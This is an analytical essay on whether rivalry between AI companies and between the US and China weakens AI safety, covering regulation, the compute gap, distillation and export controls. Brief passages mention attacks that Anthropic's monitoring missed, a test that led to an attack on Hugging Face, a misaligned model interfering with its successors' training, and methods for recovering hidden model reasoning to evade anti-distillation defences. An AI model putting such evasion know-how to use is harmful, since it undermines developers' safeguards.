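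A rival's disclosure also helped expose the problem. Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. The Office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic congressman, complained in a published letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught the attacks. That is a fair criticism of Anthropic's monitoring, but it also means that OpenAI's openness led Anthropic to find and fix a serious weakness, much as the volunteers in the race experiment copied their opponents' safe moves as well as their unsafe ones.

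### Do Chinese laboratories release models sooner?

Some analysts think companies that are behind cut more corners on safety, and cite China as an example. An article in ChinaTalk claims that Chinese laboratories tend to rush models out, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic often use their best ones internally for months before releasing them. Based on release dates, Chinese models are about seven months behind. The article adds two months to this gap to account for the difference in timing, but describes the adjustment as a personal estimate.

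There is evidence for the American half of the claim. In August 2026 Anthropic revealed that it had an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5, its strongest at the time, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The Chinese half is harder to check because it requires knowing when each company finished training a model as well as when it released it, and companies seldom publish when training finished.

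A company may also wait longer to release a model without testing it more, because the model is expensive to run or because the company is using it to build the next one. Anthropic's policy treats heavy internal use as a danger, since a misaligned model could interfere with how its successors are trained. Rivalry could thus lead one company to release a model early to win users and another to keep a model to itself to speed up its research.

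A Chinese company that releases a model quickly may also be reacting to its domestic competitors, or may lack the chips to make much use of the model internally. To show that it neglected safety, researchers would need to know which tests it ran before the release and what it did about the results. It probably ran at least some tests, because China requires security assessments.

### What a panel of experts thought

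Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which people give ratings anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then change their ratings. The experts rated the severity of 24 risks from 1 to 5, each rating only those within their own expertise.

Competitive dynamics scored 3.49, tied for the highest score with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. On average, the experts saw a 16.6% chance (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%) that competitive dynamics would lead to catastrophe by late 2030 if companies and governments carried on as they were. The estimate fell to 7% if they took practical and cost-effective precautions, a proportionally larger reduction than for the other two risks. The experts apparently thought that competition was very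 dangerous but that people could reduce the danger.

These figures are opinions, and the survey's definitions make them hard to interpret. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, so an expert who imagined a pandemic and one who imagined a market crash might have given the same number. The precautions were also vaguely defined, so experts may have had quite different policies in mind.

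More importantly, the researchers defined competitive dynamics as a race that increases the risk of developers releasing unsafe systems. Experts who used that definition had already accepted that racing makes AI less safe. They could judge how much harm would follow, but their answers are not evidence that racing has this effect.

The opinions may not be independent of the research on AI races either. Many of the paper's co-authors sat on the panel, and the co-authors include The Anh Han, who helped run the race experiment, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who has written about the dangers of race talk. When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, competition was not among the top five.

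### What a causal test would need

A good test would start with records of what companies do, since their written rules are a poor guide. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, but in April it froze part of its training work. For each model, researchers would want to know when training ended, how long safety testing lasted, how much compute and staff time the testing took, and which serious problems the company knew about at release. They would also want to know whether anyone recommended waiting and who overruled them.

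Researchers would then need to find changes in competitive pressure that had nothing to do with how dangerous the company's own model was. A rival's surprise launch might be one. If a company regularly cut its testing short after such launches, rivalry would be a likely cause.

Comparing testing times with and without a recent rival launch could still mislead. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company usually tests for 30 days, but for only 20 when a rival has launched a better model in the previous month. Rivalry seems to have shortened testing by ten days. But if the company responds to such launches with minor updates, which it normally tests for 24 days, the type of release explains six of those days and rivalry might explain only the other four. The company might also learn something from a rival's launch about which risks matter, and so have a good reason to change its testing.

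Hill and Stein could deal with problems like these because they had thousands of proteins to compare, and some research groups cared less about publishing first. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, and all of them compete. Researchers would therefore have to combine statistics with internal documents. A message ordering an earlier release because of a rival's launch date, sent before the safety team had finished its work, would be much stronger evidence than a remark to a journalist months later.

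Researchers could copy one part of Hill and Stein's work fairly easily. They could ask engineers at AI companies which checks they would run on a new model, and randomly vary how close a rival appeared to be. The answers would show whether competition affects individual judgement, though a company's leaders might require more or fewer checks than its engineers would choose.

Outside auditors like those promised in the White House Accord could collect the records if companies let them see more than finished reports. They should also note which rivals a company was worried about. OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's case for dropping its pledge refer only to other developers, without naming a country. If the pressure comes mainly from American competitors, a rule binding all American developers could relieve it, but it would do much less about pressure from China.

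## Has rivalry between governments speeded up AI development or weakened its regulation?

American officials often cite rivalry with China when they reject limits on AI. It is hard to tell whether the rivalry changes their decisions, because a politician who already dislikes regulation would also have reason to cite it.

### Washington's case against a moratorium

The day after Amodei called for a slower pace, House Speaker Mike Johnson said on CNN that Congress could not impose a moratorium "because China will overlap us" (TheWrap, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). Two days later he told reporters that AI companies "can self-regulate", and rejected an international agency for AI (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026).

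These claims don't fit together well. Johnson told CNN it was fine if the companies wanted to slow down. But if all of them did, China would catch up just as it would under a moratorium, so his objection seems to be partly to government compulsion, not only to falling behind. He could answer that companies can speed up again as soon as China gets close, whereas Congress might take months to repeal a law. That is reasonable, but it supports a law with an escape clause as much as it supports no law.

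Johnson was also arguing against a halt to AI development, which is a stronger measure than Amodei proposed. Amodei wanted to slow development and have outside evaluators work permanently inside the companies. Johnson cited China as a reason not to halt, but he did not use it to argue against audits, and he said himself that AI needed independent auditors and more transparency.

Trump took a similar position on the day of Johnson's CNN interview. He told CBS News that he wanted to keep America's lead, but added, "We can put guardrails." He also thought that the things people were warning about wouldn't happen.

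### The White House Accord

Two weeks later, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its formal title is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Each company promised four layers of checks:

- Controls that monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during training and afterwards. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should stop the model from hacking into other systems.
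- An internal team that makes sure these controls work.
- An independent auditor or evaluator who assesses them from outside.
- A committee of independent directors that receives reports from the other layers and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignores it breaks no law. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord sets up no common auditor and no single testing method. Two companies could therefore pass audits of very different difficulty. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so they will help decide how they should be supervised.

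Still, the accord didn't replace a stricter federal rule, and it could lead to one. In the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the signatories acknowledge that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. They presented the accord as a way to build trust with customers and the public, not to beat China.

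Fear of China may still explain why the accord is voluntary, given what Johnson and Trump had been saying that month. But companies usually prefer voluntary promises to rules with penalties, whether or not there is a foreign rival, and these six signed it. The accord's text doesn't show which reason mattered more.

### Trump on "globalist regulation"

Trump was firmer about international rules. On 19 November he told the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed, and would not allow, "any form of globalist regulation" that would control or stifle AI. Anews' *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) also quotes him calling AI "almost completely good", with some bad elements that people had to manage carefully.

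The longer extracts in Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* are about American leadership and prosperity, not the danger of China winning. Trump may have avoided that subject because he was a guest in China. But someone who objects to international bodies constraining the United States would oppose global AI rules even if China had no AI industry.

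His government does make international agreements about AI. Four days before the speech, the United States and nine partners, including India, Japan and the United Kingdom, signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains. Washington had also just moved to stop several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). Rivalry may therefore affect which international rules Washington accepts, since the government has been readier to join agreements that protect American technology than ones that would restrain American developers.

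### China's reply and China's rules

The Chinese government responded vaguely to the September calls for a slowdown. According to Qi, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance. He called for the open and inclusive development of AI, which leaves open whether China would slow down.

Two senior advisers were blunter in December, after Amodei and Altman published further essays on 30 November. Amodei's set out principles for AI legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, replied that "development is paramount". Gong Ke, who runs an institute for AI development strategy, said evidence and the market should set the pace, not powerful people with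 vested interests. Free Press Journal reported both men's remarks, citing the South China Morning Post.

Neither of them appears to have argued there that China must beat the United States, though Gao has expressed a similar view elsewhere. In a February 2025 *People's Daily* article quoted by Abiri, Gao called AI the "strategic commanding height for competition among major powers".

Gao's proposal for regulation is closer to Amodei's than the slogan suggests. Gao wanted to restrict systems that could go beyond their original design limits or rewrite their own goals, and an AI that builds its successor might well do both. But he would restrict only the dangerous systems, while Amodei would slow the whole process down. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the session, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross its limits. This is a problem for Gao's approach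 because a regulator can't restrict a dangerous system in time if nobody recognises it until it has acted.

Gong compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules exist alongside innovation, and he wanted companies to be required to report incidents. This comparison supports more regulation than he may have intended. Aviation authorities must certify a new aircraft before it carries passengers, a process that often takes years, and they can ground it after a crash. The same system for frontier models would be much stricter than the White House Accord.

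Gao and Gong advise the government but don't speak for it, and its leaders have sounded more worried than they have. In June 2026 Premier Li Qiang warned of "losing control of technology" and of serious consequences if governance failed to keep up, according to The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*. Xi asked Trump in Shenzhen to coordinate on keeping AI under human control, but China's account of the meeting describes no specific mechanism, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes.

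Chinese experts haven't always opposed a slowdown, either. In 2023, several backed an open letter calling for a pause on AI more advanced than GPT-4, according to the South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others*. Journalists quoted only a handful of people each time, so these reports don't show that Chinese opinion has hardened since.

China also has binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI. It has no comprehensive AI law, but in May 2026 the government confirmed it was speeding up work on one. It would be unlikely to do so if it thought it had to drop rules to win, unless the law was mainly meant to help Chinese industry. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar whom Abiri cites, argues that China's leniency towards AI companies may give them a short-term advantage over Western ones. Abiri admits that the evidence about Beijing's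 motives is circumstantial, because its officials deliberate in private.

### Europe's delay

The European Union's AI Act sets strict requirements for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as deciding who gets a job or a loan. Many of these requirements were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

Competitiveness was part of the background to the delay. In its AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025, which Abiri cites, the European Commission said it wanted Europe to become a global leader in AI and stressed the need to be more competitive. But when the Commission proposed the delay that November, it also gave the practical reason that the technical standards companies would use to comply weren't ready. Companies would struggle to prove that they met unfinished standards, so some delay was likely even without competition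 from America or China.

The EU's choice of which duties to postpone also seems to reflect concern about business costs more than about a race between states. The delay mostly helps companies that build AI into products and services. If the EU had mainly feared losing a race to build the most capable AI, it would probably have postponed the rules for frontier models first. Instead, the Commission gained the power in August 2026 to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more. However, Europe has few frontier developers and may simply be helping the companies it has.

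American pressure may also have contributed to the delay. Abiri writes that the Trump administration pushed allies to deregulate, and Vice President Vance warned at a summit in Paris in February 2025 that "excessive regulation" could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. Nobody has shown how much this pressure, or European governments' own fear of falling behind, affected the delay.

### Mutually assured deregulation

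Abiri's title, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, is a play on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side could start a nuclear war and survive. In his account, a government drops or postpones safety rules because it worries they will hold it back more than its rival. The rival then has less reason to restrain itself and does the same. Neither gains a lasting lead, and both lose protections they wanted.

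The same worry weakens international agreements, because each government avoids promises that might bind it more tightly than its competitors. Abiri's example is the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which governments discussed the dangers of frontier AI at length but firmly committed only to meeting again.

He argues that leads don't last. He points out that the United States had roughly ten times China's AI computing capacity and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. Yet between the end of 2023 and the end of 2024, the American lead on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3, and its lead on a mathematics test fell from 24.3 points to 1.6. Benchmark results like these may exaggerate how far the real gap closed, but they do show that greater American investment and computing capacity didn't keep Chinese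 models far behind.

Abiri then argues that giving up regulation makes a country less secure. In the near term, the country loses rules that help against cyberattacks and mass-produced disinformation, such as requirements to label AI-made content. Later, models could help small groups make biological weapons, and those groups would be harder to stop in a country that does not check orders for synthetic DNA. In the long term, companies racing towards AGI might deploy systems that nobody can control, and governments might lack the legal powers to intervene.

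Abiri's argument about fast-spreading technology also partly weakens his own case. Like withholding model weights, strict rules for American developers protect Americans only until attackers can get a similar capability from abroad. This objection is strongest against rules that restrict what a model can do. Checks on DNA orders or better defences for power grids would help wherever the attacker's model came from. His case is therefore more convincing for rules that protect likely targets than for rules that bind only domestic developers.

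Judging by the timing, the United States and China each seem to have loosened their rules for their own reasons, not because the other had just done so. The word "mutual" therefore doesn't fit very well. China softened its draft rules on generative AI in July 2023, three months before President Biden ordered developers to share safety test results. When Trump rescinded that order in January 2025, China kept its own rules and went on to prepare a general law. The table shows that the United States, China and the EU have also all kept or added binding rules.

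| | Binding rules | What was dropped or postponed |
|---|---|---|
| United States | California makes large frontier developers publish safety plans and report critical incidents, while federal checks are mostly voluntary | Biden's order on sharing safety test results, rescinded in January 2025 |
| China | Security assessments, filings on algorithms, and rules on deepfakes and generative AI | Blanket licensing of generative AI, removed from the 2023 draft |
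| European Union | The AI Act, with fines for developers of general-purpose models since August 2026 | Duties for high-risk uses, postponed to 2027 and 2028 |

New AI laws took effect in California and Illinois in 2026. States don't conduct foreign policy, so their politicians can leave the rivalry with China to Washington, but national politicians have cited that rivalry in trying to block state regulation. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have banned state AI regulation for ten years, and its supporters warned that America would otherwise lose the AI race. Abiri calls the argument from national security "nearly irresistible", but Congress did not enact the ban.

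### Lobbying and party politics

Companies have often used China to argue for policies that suited them anyway. Abiri gives several examples from submissions to the White House in March 2025. OpenAI argued that state AI laws might undermine national security, and Google wanted a federal law to override state rules on frontier models. Anthropic, whose chief executive now wants a limit on the speed of AI development, urged the government to remove barriers to rapid AI deployment.

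The tactic of citing China to oppose regulation is older than the current AI boom. When Mark Zuckerberg prepared to testify to the Senate in 2018, his notes included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. The issue then was monopoly power, not AI safety, which suggests that some executives will bring up China whatever regulation they face. They also use arguments unrelated to China, as when Altman said in 2023 that OpenAI might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the new rules.

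Large companies also have good access to officials. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others met government officials at the White House to clear up confusion about the regulation of frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes smaller AI companies as unhappy with the rulebook's secrecy. Because outsiders haven't seen the rulebook, they can't easily judge whether fear of China or the companies at the meeting influenced it more.

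Lobbying and rivalry aren't completely separate causes, because a lobbyist who warns about China is more persuasive if officials already fear it. Giving each a fixed share of the blame would therefore be a mistake. Without the rivalry, companies would still have lobbied against rules, but they would have had a weaker argument.

Party politics may explain the biggest American reversal better than either of them. Biden also insisted that "America — not China — must lead the world" in AI, but he thought leadership required safeguards. The Republican Party's platform of July 2024 promised to repeal his executive order for hindering innovation and imposing left-wing ideas, and didn't mention China in that passage. Trump then described the order's requirements as a threat to American technological leadership.

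Trump had promised to repeal the order well before January 2025, when he returned to office and DeepSeek released a model that nearly matched OpenAI's best. The release could be cited as a sign that rivalry was intensifying, but it can't explain his decision and at most made it easier to defend.

### Has state rivalry made AI development faster?

No study seems to have separated the effect of state rivalry on the speed of AI development from that of commercial investment. They are hard to separate because the same event often increases both rivalry and investment. DeepSeek's model, for example, alarmed politicians because it was a Chinese success and American companies because it was a cheap competitor. If those companies then spent more, they might have done so even without rivalry between the governments.

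The commercial motive is strong enough to sustain a fast race by itself. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Altman and Zuckerberg, unlike Amodei, see the race mainly as economic, according to The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026). The American government would have had to spend about $11 billion in 2024 just to add a tenth to that year's private investment in AI.

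Governments can also help AI developers in ways that money can't easily replace. Data centres need electricity, and companies need government permits to build power stations. In its March 2025 submission, Anthropic warned that American developers might have to move overseas if the United States didn't meet their energy needs, and that authoritarian governments were already courting them. If officials approve power projects sooner because they fear China, rivalry between states speeds up AI development in a way that private investment couldn't. Researchers could look for this effect by comparing how long similar projects waited for approval before and after officials began to treat AI as a matter of national security.

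The Chinese state seems more interested in using AI than in reaching superintelligence first. According to Digital Watch's *China's AI+ Economy*, Gong Ke has said that the government's AI Plus plan stresses adoption over AGI and aims for 70% use of AI agents by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. Wide adoption could still speed up frontier development by giving Chinese companies more customers and revenue. American pressure may also have had an effect. Abiri argues that chip restrictions pushed Chinese developers to find more efficient methods.

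Blocking regulation can also speed up development, but by no more than the regulation would have slowed it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company releases a new model every 26 weeks and a testing rule would add four weeks. Without the rule, the company would release models about 15% more often. If it could do half of the extra testing while the model was still in training, the rule would add only two weeks, and blocking it would make releases about 8% more frequent. The Californian law mostly requires plans and reports, so avoiding a law like that probably saves even less time.

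A speed limit of the kind Amodei proposed in November would make a much larger difference. If fear of China prevents governments from adopting one, state rivalry may speed up AI development more by blocking that policy than through all the rules it has helped to weaken. But this is true only if governments would otherwise have adopted a limit, which is doubtful in the United States because Trump and Johnson generally dislike regulation.

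## Could the United States slow down without losing its lead over China?

People who fear both rushed AI development and a Chinese victory often want the United States to get ahead of China and then use its lead to make AI safe. Aschenbrenner favoured this plan in 2024. In September 2026 Amodei turned it into a rule that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because if they slow down by more, Chinese projects that haven't slowed "will pull ahead". Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at GovAI, quotes the rule in an essay criticising the strategy behind it.

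Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability, if companies spent it on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. But most estimates put Chinese models only about seven months behind, so under his rule the United States can't take even one extra year unless its lead grows or China slows down too.

### Amodei's proposals for legislation

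In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei named five elements that a law on frontier AI should have:

- Companies would have to assess the risks of their models.
- Their models would have to undergo testing and auditing.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, with much the same access as employees.
- Speed limits would prevent full recursive self-improvement.
- Companies would have to pace the growth of frontier capabilities.

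He still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first.

The speed limit is the most specific of the five. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Amodei suggested a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a company couldn't use a new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period for itself and said it might lengthen it.

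How much a waiting period slows a company depends on how much the new model would have helped its researchers. Suppose they would get 20% more done with it than with the previous model. Keeping it out of research for 90 days would then lose the company 18 days of progress at the old pace, and keeping it out for 14 days would lose about three. If the new model would double their output, the same waits would lose 90 days and 14 days. The limit therefore slows a company little now and more as AI takes over more of the research, which is when Amodei most wants a way to slow down.

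In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz supports much of Dario Amodei's plan but doubts that risk reports would restrain a company determined to game them. By his summary, Amodei answers worries about China by saying that the United States has other ways to hold China back and a big enough lead to take reasonable precautions. Amodei backed the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills to help hold China back. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei believes.

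### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, combines each model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. By that measure, every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

Scores for individual models can be very uncertain. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025, scored 145.3, slightly less than OpenAI's o3, released five months earlier. But Epoch's range for Qwen3-Max ran from 139.8 to 153.2. That extends from below o3-mini, a small OpenAI model from January 2025, to above GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. The average over several years is more reliable than any one comparison, though it is less informative about the gap today.

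Newer estimates put the gap at less than seven months. 80,000 Hours puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. That comparison includes open models from every country, but Chinese companies make most of the capable ones, so China may have narrowed the gap. ChinaTalk adds two months for American models that companies have not released, which would raise the estimate again.

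All these figures measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese ones are now. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes this from a forward-looking gap, which is how long Chinese companies will take to match today's best American model. The forward-looking gap matters more to someone deciding whether to slow down, but it is harder to estimate because any estimate depends on guesses about future chips, talent and how much AI will speed up research. It could be much longer than seven months if Chinese companies have kept up mainly by following American ones.

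### How much does China gain by following?

According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that the leading American companies have roughly 16 times as much compute as the leading Chinese ones, including what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how AI capabilities have grown with compute in the past, IFP expects that advantage to produce a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that distillation shortens the lead by about 6.5 months, which leaves a gap close to the one Epoch observes.

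The match is encouraging, but the distillation figure is based on little evidence, such as experiments that DeepSeek published with its R1 model. War on the Rocks warns that distillation's share of China's catch-up would be complex to work out, because other factors also contribute.

ChinaTalk prefers the broader term "drafting", from cycling, where a rider saves energy by staying close behind the leader. A company a few months behind can use efficiency improvements that others have already proved, and buy training data and practice environments for a fraction of what the leaders paid. Epoch AI points out that knowing something is possible encourages others to put effort into it. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, even though DeepMind had published limited information about it. Several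 companies also built reasoning models soon after OpenAI released the first one.

For these reasons ChinaTalk suspects that following the United States saves China somewhat more than 6.5 months. But its estimates are hard to reconcile. If China is nine months behind once unreleased American models are counted, and following saves it more than 6.5 months, then it would be over 15 months behind on its own. The American advantage in compute explains only about 13 of those months. The United States might have other advantages, such as better researchers and more room to experiment, or one of the estimates may be too high.

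If drafting saves China roughly six months, slower American progress would slow China as well. Chinese companies could still copy existing American models, so they would probably keep closing the gap for a while. To move past the frontier, they would have to make discoveries themselves, with far less compute. On IFP's figures, an American halt of seven months might bring China roughly level. A halt of well over 13 months would probably put China ahead, because by then its own compute would have been enough to reach the frontier without copying.

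American companies are also trying to stop distillation directly. CNAS (2026) explains that a developer who copies a model can target particular skills by choosing what to ask it and how often. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect this kind of questioning. ChinaTalk reports Anthropic's early estimate that this has cut the data harvested by 90 to 99%. OpenAI says hired testers now recover hidden reasoning less than 1% of the time, down from 54%.

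Both companies are assessing their own defences, which can be evaded. Middlemen in China resell access to Claude through foreign addresses, and some also sell the questions and answers as training data. Researchers have shown that a model can learn to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, an answer and a short summary. Hiding the reasoning gives the least protection against copying programming skills, because customers have to see the code and the steps a model takes on their computers, and can run tests to check whether they worked. In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed about 16 million exchanges in which Chinese companies had copied Claude. Roughly 13 million came from one company, MiniMax, which concentrated on programming, the skill that matters most for building better AI.

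The new defences may eventually show whether IFP is right. If distillation is worth half a year and the defences work, Chinese models should fall further behind. If the gap stays at seven months, either the defences are failing or distillation mattered less than IFP thought. But stopping distillation would also make Chinese companies less dependent on new American models, which would remove one reason to expect an American slowdown to slow China.

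### What would it cost to use less compute?

If sixteen times as much compute, or four doublings, is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth 3.25 months. American companies that gave up half their compute would therefore fall about 3.25 months behind where they would otherwise have been. The delay is short for such a drastic cut because each further step in capability requires multiplying compute.

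80,000 Hours compares the benefit of distillation, which IFP put at about half the 13-month gap, to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. Four times as many chips is two doublings, so a benefit of 6.5 months again works out to 3.25 months per doubling. The figures are consistent, but both probably come from the same calculation, so their agreement isn't independent evidence that 3.25 is right.

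Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* uses a different conversion, in which ten times the compute is worth a lead of one to two years, or 3.6 to 7.2 months per doubling. At the upper end, halving American compute would erase the whole seven-month lead. But the upper end is hard to reconcile with the observed gap. It implies that a 16-fold American advantage in compute should put China 29 months behind, so Chinese companies would have to be making up about 22 months by following American ones.

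The loss also depends on how drafting changes as the lead shrinks. The table applies two assumptions to IFP's figures. In the first, Chinese companies always recover half of the lead that compute would give, and in the second they always recover 6.5 months.

| American compute | Advantage over China | Lead from compute alone | Lead if China recovers half | Lead if China recovers 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
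| Unchanged | 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Halved | 8 times | 9.75 months | 4.9 months | 3.25 months |
| Quartered | 4 times | 6.5 months | 3.25 months | None |

Recovering half seems more realistic, because there is less to copy from a leader who is closer. In that case, halving American compute would shorten the American lead by only about 1.6 months, because the United States would be 3.25 months behind its original schedule and China would be 1.6 months behind its own.

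These are the effects of a single cut. A company that always has half the compute it otherwise would stays 3.25 months behind its original schedule, but a company whose compute is frozen keeps falling further behind. If it had planned to double its compute every year, a two-year freeze would leave it with a quarter of the planned amount.

Most safety rules would use far less compute than this. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2%. If that meant giving up 2% of compute, the delay would be about three days at 3.25 months per doubling. The estimate excludes a pause, which most of its advocates want only if China pauses too.

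The calculation works best for small changes in the near future. It assumes that compute will keep affecting progress as it has in the past, and recursive self-improvement could change that. If AI does most of the research, a company with half as many chips as its rival can run only half as many AI researchers, and might fall further behind with each generation.

### Slowing research or delaying releases

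Limits on compute, or on using AI to automate research, slow the growth of capabilities. Delaying the release of finished models for longer testing does not, because companies can keep building better models and using them internally.

Noah Smith, whose blog Noahpinion published a series from the Institute for Progress, thinks the biggest question in the pacing debate is whether to curb the use of AI to design better AI. Such a curb would target the process that worries Amodei most, but it is hard to define because programmers now use AI for much of their ordinary work. According to The New Indian Express, Amodei concedes that limits on what goes into AI development may be "gameable". Inspectors can measure compute more easily, but a limit on compute would also restrict useful products and safety research unless the law exempted them.

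Delaying releases is better for the American lead than slowing development. In ChinaTalk's example, copying American models puts China about six months ahead of where it would otherwise be, and American companies hold each model for an extra six months. Chinese companies would then have to wait six months longer to copy anything new, so the real gap might stay the same or even widen. This works only if the models stay secret. A thief could take the weights before the release, and new methods might still spread when researchers changed jobs.

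Delaying a model's release would give testers more time to find flaws before the public can use it, and software companies more time to fix weaknesses that it might exploit. But it wouldn't give alignment researchers more time before the next, more capable model exists. It could also leave companies with much stronger internal systems than outsiders know about. Harm can also occur before release, as it did when a test led to the attack on Hugging Face.

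A six-month delay would also make the American lead look smaller, because Epoch dates models by their release. A seven-month gap could at first appear to shrink to about one month, even if American companies had lost nothing. Politicians who relied on that figure might end the policy just as it began to work.

Either policy would cost American companies some revenue, leaving them less to spend on chips. According to ChinaTalk, that revenue wouldn't necessarily go to Chinese companies. Governments could also combine the two policies, with modest limits on automated research and longer testing before release.

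### How export controls work

Amodei's other way to gain time is to lengthen the lead by slowing China down. According to 80,000 Hours, American export controls do this at several points in chip production. Only ASML, a Dutch company, can make the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the American and Dutch governments have blocked sales of these machines to China since 2019. Since December 2024, American rules have also stopped sales of the very fast memory that AI chips need. Other rules forbid Nvidia from selling its best chips to Chinese companies.

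80,000 Hours estimates that the United States produces about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. But leading American companies can use only about 16 times as much as leading Chinese companies, largely because Chinese companies get hold of American chips. By the end of 2027, American chips will provide about two thirds of China's AI computing power.

Chinese companies buy some of these chips legally. In January 2026 the United States approved sales of the H200, one of Nvidia's top chips, and Chinese companies also bought more than a million graphics cards that fall just under the legal limits. Smugglers bring in others. One group in a network that moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth of chips replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand.

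The main way Chinese companies get to use chips they can't buy is by renting them in foreign data centres, usually in Malaysia or Singapore. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers. They carried their training data in suitcases, each holding 15 hard drives, because sending it over the internet could have taken months. They planned to fly home with the finished model.

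In November 2026 Washington moved to stop several countries from giving Chinese companies this kind of remote access. The rule on overseas data centres could matter a lot, because the estimate of 16-fold compute includes rented chips. If China lost every American chip, its compute would fall to about a third, which at 3.25 months per doubling would set it back by about five months. A ban on renting would set it back less, since many of the American chips it uses are already in China. Officials would also have to find out who was really renting the chips, and a Chinese company could rent through a foreign subsidiary or a middleman.

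### Do the controls hold China back?

There is good evidence that export controls limit China's supply of AI chips, at least where governments enforce them. After Washington threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began to require export permits for AI chips, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. Some of that trade may have moved to other countries. Huawei, China's leading chip designer, could use Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its AI chips in 2026, and relied on stockpiles, smuggling and slower substitutes for the rest.

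Chinese developers also complain of a shortage of GPUs, the chips that run AI. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* quotes one who called his colleagues experts at "extracting as much as possible from as few GPUs as possible". He thought they were still unwilling to take the risks that would let them define the next big idea.

The size of the effect is less certain. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that the controls make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. On a fixed budget, a company would fall behind by about two thirds of a doubling in compute, or just over two months. The project also cites reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025. That four-fold difference is two doublings, or a delay of 6.5 months.

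Much of China's disadvantage may therefore come from having less money. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee that both export controls and limited capital restrict Chinese AI companies, especially startups. But the two causes overlap, because a company can't spend money on chips that export controls keep it from buying, and with fewer chips it has fewer customers and less revenue.

DeepSeek's success in January 2025 convinced many people that the chip export controls had failed. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* argues that controls affect a whole industry more than any single training run. A country with few chips can still gather enough to train one excellent model, but it will struggle to train many models, run experiments and serve millions of customers at the same time. The article also blames late enforcement, since Nvidia's H20 chip kept reaching China for months after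 warnings that it was useful for reasoning models.

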